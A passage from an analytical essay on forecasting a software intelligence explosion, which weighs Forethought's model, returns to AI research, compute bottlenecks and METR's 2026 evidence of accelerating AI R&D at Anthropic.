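Brains make it very likely that learning methods can become more data-efficient, although the possible gain could be anywhere from one to five orders of magnitude, depending on how much the senses contribute. The possible savings in computation could be several orders of magnitude or almost nothing. Brains also provide some evidence on whether better methods work at scale, because a human lifetime of learning involves more computation than Chinchilla's training run. A method that matched human learning at that scale would be useful even if it could not benefit from more data.

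Researchers looking for a much better learning method can study brains, which gives them an advantage over searching an abstract space of designs, but they do not yet know which features make human learning so efficient. Evolution's success is also weak evidence about how much effort a deliberate search would take. Natural selection acted on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, but it involved no reasoning about why any design worked.

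Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient in recent years, despite enormous spending on AI. The problem may be hard, or companies may have had little reason to solve it. A company can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of uses, so buying more data may be more profitable than learning to do without it. If weak incentives are the reason, automated researchers might find improvements that people have neglected. The BabyLM results suggest that these will not be easy to find. BabyLM contestants do have a reason to look, and they have made only slow progress, though with far smaller budgets than the leading companies.

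## How much should the argument change a forecast of rapid progress?

The number of untried designs should barely change a forecast, because it would be just as large if AI progress were about to stall. A forecast depends much more on how far automation speeds up research, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how much computation it takes to test them. The evidence on all three is thin, though it improved in the second half of 2026.

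### Weighing the evidence

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that large gains exist and that automated researchers could find them soon. She then learns that the design space is vast and mostly untried. She was certain to learn this if the hypothesis is true, and had, say, a 98% chance of learning it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 4 by the ratio of these likelihoods, 1/0.98, which raises her estimate from 20% to 20.3%.

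Evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would raise the same 20% probability to 43%. All these figures are illustrative, but they show why one informative experiment can matter more than any count of designs.

Most sceptics of rapid progress doubt that the remaining algorithmic gains are easy to find or that they last at scale, and the number of possible designs has no bearing on either doubt. The argument is more relevant to the few sceptics who think developers have already tried nearly everything, who should change their minds when they learn how few combinations anyone has tested.

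Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, would raise its probability from 20% to 69%. Muon helped in the NanoGPT speedrun, in the contest for models of tabular data and in Kimi-K2, but these successes mostly reflect one discovery, so they should change a forecast much less than three separate discoveries would.

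### Forethought's simulation

The most detailed public attempt to turn such considerations into a forecast is Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion. It starts when AI systems can replace every researcher at an AI company. Each person gives way to 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends mainly on three numbers:

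| Parameter | Meaning | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How much faster software improves once AI does the research | 2x to 32x | 8x |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | Doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research effort | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to effective limits | Efficiency gains that remain, estimated partly from human learning | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

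The initial speed-up is far below 900x because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. In Forethought's simple economic model, 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together these give about 15x. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10x to 28x. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

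The second parameter, r, determines whether progress then accelerates. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software adds more than enough effort to offset the growing difficulty of the next, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

### What returns and headroom each do

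A simplified version of the model shows how r and headroom interact. Let T be the time that the first doubling takes. If r stays fixed, the doubling after k earlier ones takes

T × 2^(pk(1/r − 1))

where p measures how strongly the pace of research responds to extra labour. If p = 1, twice the labour gives twice the pace. Forethought's median is 0.3, at which twice the labour makes research only about 23% faster. An improvement of 6 orders of magnitude takes about 20 doublings, and one of 16 takes about 53.

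| Returns (r) | Response to labour (p) | Time for 6 orders of magnitude | Time for 16 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 8.3T | 9.1T |
| 0.8 | 1 | 164T | 51,000T |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 15T | 25T |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 34T | 276T |

If training efficiency had been doubling every six months and automation made progress eight times as fast, T would be about 23 days. In the first row, the software would improve by 6 orders of magnitude in about six months and by another 10 orders of magnitude in less than three more weeks. In the second row, the first 6 orders of magnitude would take about ten years, and all 16 would take over 3,000 years.

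Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on r, and headroom limits how far the acceleration can go. If r is 0.8 and p is 1, learning that the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away instead of 6 would make no practical difference to a forecast for this century.

The results in the lower half of the table are less extreme. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.8, progress of 6 orders of magnitude takes 34T, only about 1.7 times as long as it would at a constant pace. Progress could be very fast for a while even without self-sustaining acceleration, if the initial speed-up was large.

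In the full simulation, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at the median of 1.2, it drops to 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. Progress therefore accelerates for only the first 1.8 orders of magnitude if the limit is 11 away, or the first 2.7 if it is 16 away.

The argument from the design space could affect the calculation only here. Someone convinced that the space contains much better designs could set the limit further away, which would prolong an acceleration already under way. But Forethought gives about a 40% chance that r is below 1 from the start. In that case, a more distant limit would make progress slow down more gradually but wouldn't make it accelerate.

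Forethought acknowledges that its rule for how r falls could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from the limit, if the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software has almost reached it.

### Which assumption drives the result?

Forethought ran the simulation many times with different parameter values. It reports the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, and assumes that software has supplied half of that progress. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

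The last column of the next table gives a simpler calculation, in which progress stays at its new pace after the initial speed-up and never reaches a limit. Forethought spreads its probability for the initial speed-up evenly over the four doublings from 2x to 32x, so the chance of a speed-up of at least 6x is about 60%.

| Progress at recent rates | Software pace required | Forethought's simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
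|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 6x | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 20x | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 18x | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 60x | 12% | 0% |

The two results for a full year are almost the same with no feedback and no limit, because runs that accelerate in the simulation roughly offset runs that slow down. Forethought's headline estimate of about 60% therefore depends mostly on its assumed initial speed-up, which comes largely from surveys and judgement. Returns and headroom matter much more for the extreme outcomes in the bottom two rows, which a constant pace is too slow to reach.

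Forethought says that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously and that it doesn't "put much faith in the specific numbers". The model doesn't specify how AI systems would improve software, for example by inventing architectures or generating training data. It also assumes that added efficiency will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. Allowing for the time needed to train each new AI system barely changes the results. Another version of the model starts with today's AI systems and lets the speed-up build over five years. In that version, the chance of at least ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, but the values for r and for the distance to the limits are also more optimistic.

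### Do diminishing returns rule out an acceleration?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known academic case against rapid self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that any slow part of the research process can hold back the rest, and that claims of extraordinary growth need unusually strong evidence. Those who predict a break with past trends bear the burden of proof, and the number of untried designs is not enough evidence to meet it.

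But diminishing returns alone do not make r less than 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. With r that high, that research might have accelerated if it had been fully automated, despite diminishing returns. For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply an r of about a third.

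Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers can do. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence would grow explosively. It is a weaker objection to Forethought's forecast, because that forecast is measured in years of AI progress at the recent rate, which already reflects any diminishing returns from computation to ability. By Forethought's account, three years of progress at that rate separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

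The harder problem is to measure r for AI research. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4, based on the efficiency of image-recognition systems and the number of researchers in that field. It then adjusted the figure several times:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
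| Computation for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

A chain of adjustments like this can easily end above or below 1, and the fourth row is especially important. In Forethought's model, labour and computation each account for half of the research input. If both had grown at the same rate in the past, holding computation fixed would halve the return to labour, reducing r from 4 to 2. Scaling the later adjustments to match would give a final figure of about 0.8.

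Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the leading AI models. Because those models have grown with the supply of chips, companies cannot run many more such experiments than before, yet progress has continued. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the model's central estimate depend on a judgement about how much experiments matter.

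### Limited computation for experiments

A million automated researchers at one company would still have to share its chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that, in 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An automated laboratory would therefore start with a lot of computation for testing ideas, but far more researchers would compete for it.

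Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computation start out equally important. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the research input while computation stays fixed. If it is 0.8, the maximum is 16x. If it is 1, as Forethought assumes, there is no maximum. A modest change in the elasticity can therefore turn an explosion into a single doubling of speed. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

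In an earlier Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that researchers have workarounds. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a test run becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory can run ten times as many tests of that kind on the same chips. More careful planning and fewer bugs would also save computation.

This reply is strong for small experiments and weaker for large ones. Small tests that need less compute still do not show which improvements will work at the scale of the largest models. Testing at that scale will take as much compute as before if a laboratory keeps using all its chips to train the best model it can.

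AI researchers seem to think that having less computation would slow their work but not stop it. Forethought cites interviews in which they guessed that having a tenth of the computation would slow their progress by 40%. On that estimate, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would make about six times as much progress, if they avoided duplicating each other's work. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold cut, and full automation might cut the computation available to each researcher several hundredfold.

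### Research taste

Choosing the right experiments matters more when experiments are scarce. The *AI Futures Model*, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, therefore treats research taste, the skill of choosing them well, as a separate source of progress. It draws on a survey estimate that top researchers get about 3.7 times as much out of their experiments as median researchers do. For example, if a median researcher found 4 improvements in 100 experiments, a top researcher might find about 15 with the same computation.

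A skill gap of this size could help AI systems make progress despite limited computation, but the gap is modest. Leading companies already employ many of the best researchers, so AI systems that only matched them would add less than 3.7x. Larger gains would require AI systems with better taste than any person, and the survey does not show how much better taste can get.

The evidence on whether AI systems have good taste is mixed. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, this win rate doesn't measure how much the model's choices were worth.

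Agents did worse on a more demanding test, InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, in which agents try to discover a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation. These early results cover a single method, so they don't show that agents cannot make other discoveries.

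InnovationEval is more relevant to the argument than most tests of AI research because it measures whether agents can find something new. In the speedrun experiments, most of the agents' gains came from methods that resembled published ones.

### What companies have measured

The most striking figures come from tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the average speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x over successive models. But Anthropic reported at that stage that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

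These two findings are compatible. Suppose a laboratory's work consists of two equally costly stages, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, so the laboratory becomes about twice as efficient. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the stages that AI cannot improve become the bottleneck. Some stages also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

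OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers a broader range of everyday research. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

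OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computation or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people. That is a substantial benefit, though the answers came from the company's own staff and a three-month trade may understate the long-term value.

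Anthropic employees report much larger benefits. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those with access to the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that benefit.

The difference between 1.7 and 12 probably comes more from the questions than from the two companies' models. People asked about giving up colleagues have to consider all of a team's work, whereas people estimating their own productivity may consider only the tasks they use AI for. The Anthropic figure also came from informal polls and interviews. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated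 answers to such questions.

### Has progress already sped up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express, METR's central estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

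METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. People still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

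This is the strongest evidence so far that automation can speed up AI research. It is much more informative than the size of the design space, because the acceleration could easily have failed to appear. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it to be so large.

The estimate is still fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the comparison includes models from other companies. Most of the benchmarks have clear answers, so progress may have been slower on more complicated work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check some of the conclusions that matter most here. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's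 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details would help others go faster.

Part of the acceleration may come from a single invention. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which made a one-time jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR likewise thinks that AI assistance probably played a smaller role than other factors in late 2025. An acceleration due to one new method would show that a large gain existed, but not that automated researchers could keep finding more.

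METR's estimate suggests that the bottom of Forethought's range is too low. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI assistance alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, software progress must now be about 2.4 times as fast to produce that effect. Forethought's lowest value for full automation is only 2x, even though people still do much of the research today. Raising the bottom of the range to 2.4x would increase the chance of a speed-up of at least 6x from 60% to about 65%. This change is modest, but far larger than the one that follows from counting designs.

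### From faster progress to self-sustaining progress

Faster progress does not mean that r is above 1. The pace may double because AI adds a great deal of research effort, then slow as further improvements become harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, therefore estimates how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

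One test of whether AI progress can sustain itself combines three quantities: how much efficiency improves when research effort grows, how much each point of capability adds to research effort, and how many points an efficiency gain is worth. Capability is measured in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On the paper's figures, progress sustains itself if each additional point increases research productivity by at least 15%.

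The recent figure seems to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff claimed that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of roughly that period, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably an overestimate. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

Their conclusion could change if algorithms are improving faster than they assume. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in line with the older estimate by Ho and colleagues. With Ho's more recent best guess of 10x a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same 9% would exceed it. However, research effort has probably grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They stress that their calculation is rough and that the feedback seems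 to be getting stronger.

The paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment. If self-reported productivity at Anthropic doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, that alone would meet the 15% threshold, as long as the new model scored less than about five points higher. But such reports are unreliable, and research effort includes computation for experiments as well as people's productivity on their tasks.

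Opinions still differ widely on how close AI research is to being automated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. The UK's AI Security Institute is more cautious. Its *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

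Forecasts made before this evidence are probably out of date. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation, which combines hardware with efficiency gains, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Forecasters who would have considered a 1.9x acceleration at one company unlikely in 2025 should now give faster progress a higher probability, although that acceleration falls short of a tripling across the field.

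### Experiments that would tell us more

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that theory and historical data could advance the debate little further. Their central estimates of r for image recognition, game-playing and language models were all above 1, but the uncertainty was very large, and the estimates taken together fell on both sides of 1. The measures behind them were also poor. For instance, a count of papers about language models misses ideas that came from research on images. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead, they estimated r at roughly 1 before accounting for fixed computation. They estimated that computation made up about two-thirds of research spending, which would reduce the return to labour alone to around 0.3.

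One proposed experiment would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements each team finds. This would directly test whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper version, in which AI agents replace some of the human teams, or a survey asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both.

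Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to measure how much software progress comes from better data, and to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The last question bears most directly on the design-space argument, because the answer would show whether a search that uses little computation can find gains that matter. But testing this at the scale of the leading models takes as much computation as training those models, so only a few companies could do it.
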